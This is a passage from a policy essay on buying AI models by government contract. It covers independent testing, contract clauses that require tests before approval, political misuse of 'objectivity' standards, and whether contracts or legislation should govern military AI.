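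Private evaluators could carry out some safety assessments if they are independent. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon relies on Scale AI, one of its language model vendors, to develop a framework for testing such models. Industry leaders have also urged the Pentagon to let "more mature vendors" certify their own software. Toh and Ayoub compare this to the US aviation regulator's reliance on Boeing to oversee its own safety, which experts believe contributed to the design flaws behind two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. An agency with few evaluators would do better to automate checks on low-risk tools and reserve its experts for systems that can do irreversible harm.

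If the workload grows anyway, tests may become a formality. Good evidence from outside AI procurement supports this worry. The Nimrod aircraft had a completed safety case, and English hospitals often neglect a legal duty to assess software. The illustrative clause has the same weakness because it pays for any "completed" report, even a thin one. The contract should define completion as the results of every listed test, including failures, plus an explanation for any test the evaluators dropped.

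Courtney's plan carries a related risk because it provides for automatic approval at the lowest level, to keep the certification board from becoming a bottleneck. If that means a model passes when the board misses its deadline, an overloaded board would approve models that nobody had examined. First-article approval handles delay better, since the government's silence never counts as approval. No government has published results from a clause like this one, so it is still debatable whether better drafting would keep AI evaluations meaningful.

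### Political use of safety criteria

Officials can also use a test to punish a company or control what a model says. The Pentagon's order for benchmarks of model "objectivity" gives this objection some support. *Governance as a "Blocker"* criticises the department for making an undefined quality a primary purchasing standard without telling contracting officers how to assess it. In the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, technology policy director Mark Dalton asks what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions. He accepts that military AI needs factual accuracy, but thinks the order mixes that need with political positioning.

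The risk is smaller when a criterion names a harm that people with different politics can measure in the same way. Evaluators who disagree about immigration can still count how many summaries leave out a claimant's deadline, though they may never agree on whether a summary is "ideological". As with GSA's clause, it would help if the agency published the measures and pass marks but not the questions, and it should also let suppliers challenge the scoring. These safeguards follow from ordinary principles of fair purchasing but have little track record in AI contracts. They would not stop a government from excluding a company for other reasons, since it could choose another legal ground.

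### Contracts or legislation

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and argues that it is inadequate for questions such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can change it privately. OpenAI amended its terms on surveillance within days of announcing its Pentagon deal, after a public backlash rather than a formal legal review.

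Enforcement is also slow, so a contested use will already have happened by the time anyone rules on it. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that objects to how the government uses its product usually has to keep performing and seek money later. Other transaction agreements fall outside the statute that governs such disputes, so the supplier has only the procedures it negotiated. If a developer sells through an integrator, the limits on use may be in a separate commercial agreement.

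Daniel Castro, arguing from the government's side, similarly concludes that neither executive pressure nor private contract terms should settle the rules for surveillance and autonomous weapons (ITIF, *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute*, 2026).

These criticisms mainly concern suppliers' attempts to restrict the government. They apply less to a test condition, which the government imposes on the supplier. The benefits agency does not need a court to enforce the illustrative clause, because it can withhold $800,000 and keep the tool out of use. Contracts can also influence a product earlier than most laws do. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) argues that procurement lets governments turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements while companies are still designing a system. Kim and Kesari add that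 states can improve their contracts without waiting for new AI legislation.

That last advantage is real, because legislation has been slow. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act, a broader AI bill. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called on lawmakers to use the annual defence bill instead. Toh and Ayoub suggest starting from Senator Peter Welch's AI AWARE Act, which would require the Pentagon to submit annual risk assessments.

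Tillipman's criticism applies fully, however, when the government itself wants to skip the test. A supplier that gets paid sooner has no reason to object, and the claimants or civilians the system might harm are not parties to the contract. The deputy head's written reasons help only if someone outside the agency reads them. A statute could require every high-risk AI contract to include a test condition and require agencies to send each waiver to Congress or an independent auditor. The agency would still choose the test and the pass mark, since a legislature cannot know how many errors are tolerable in a particular office.
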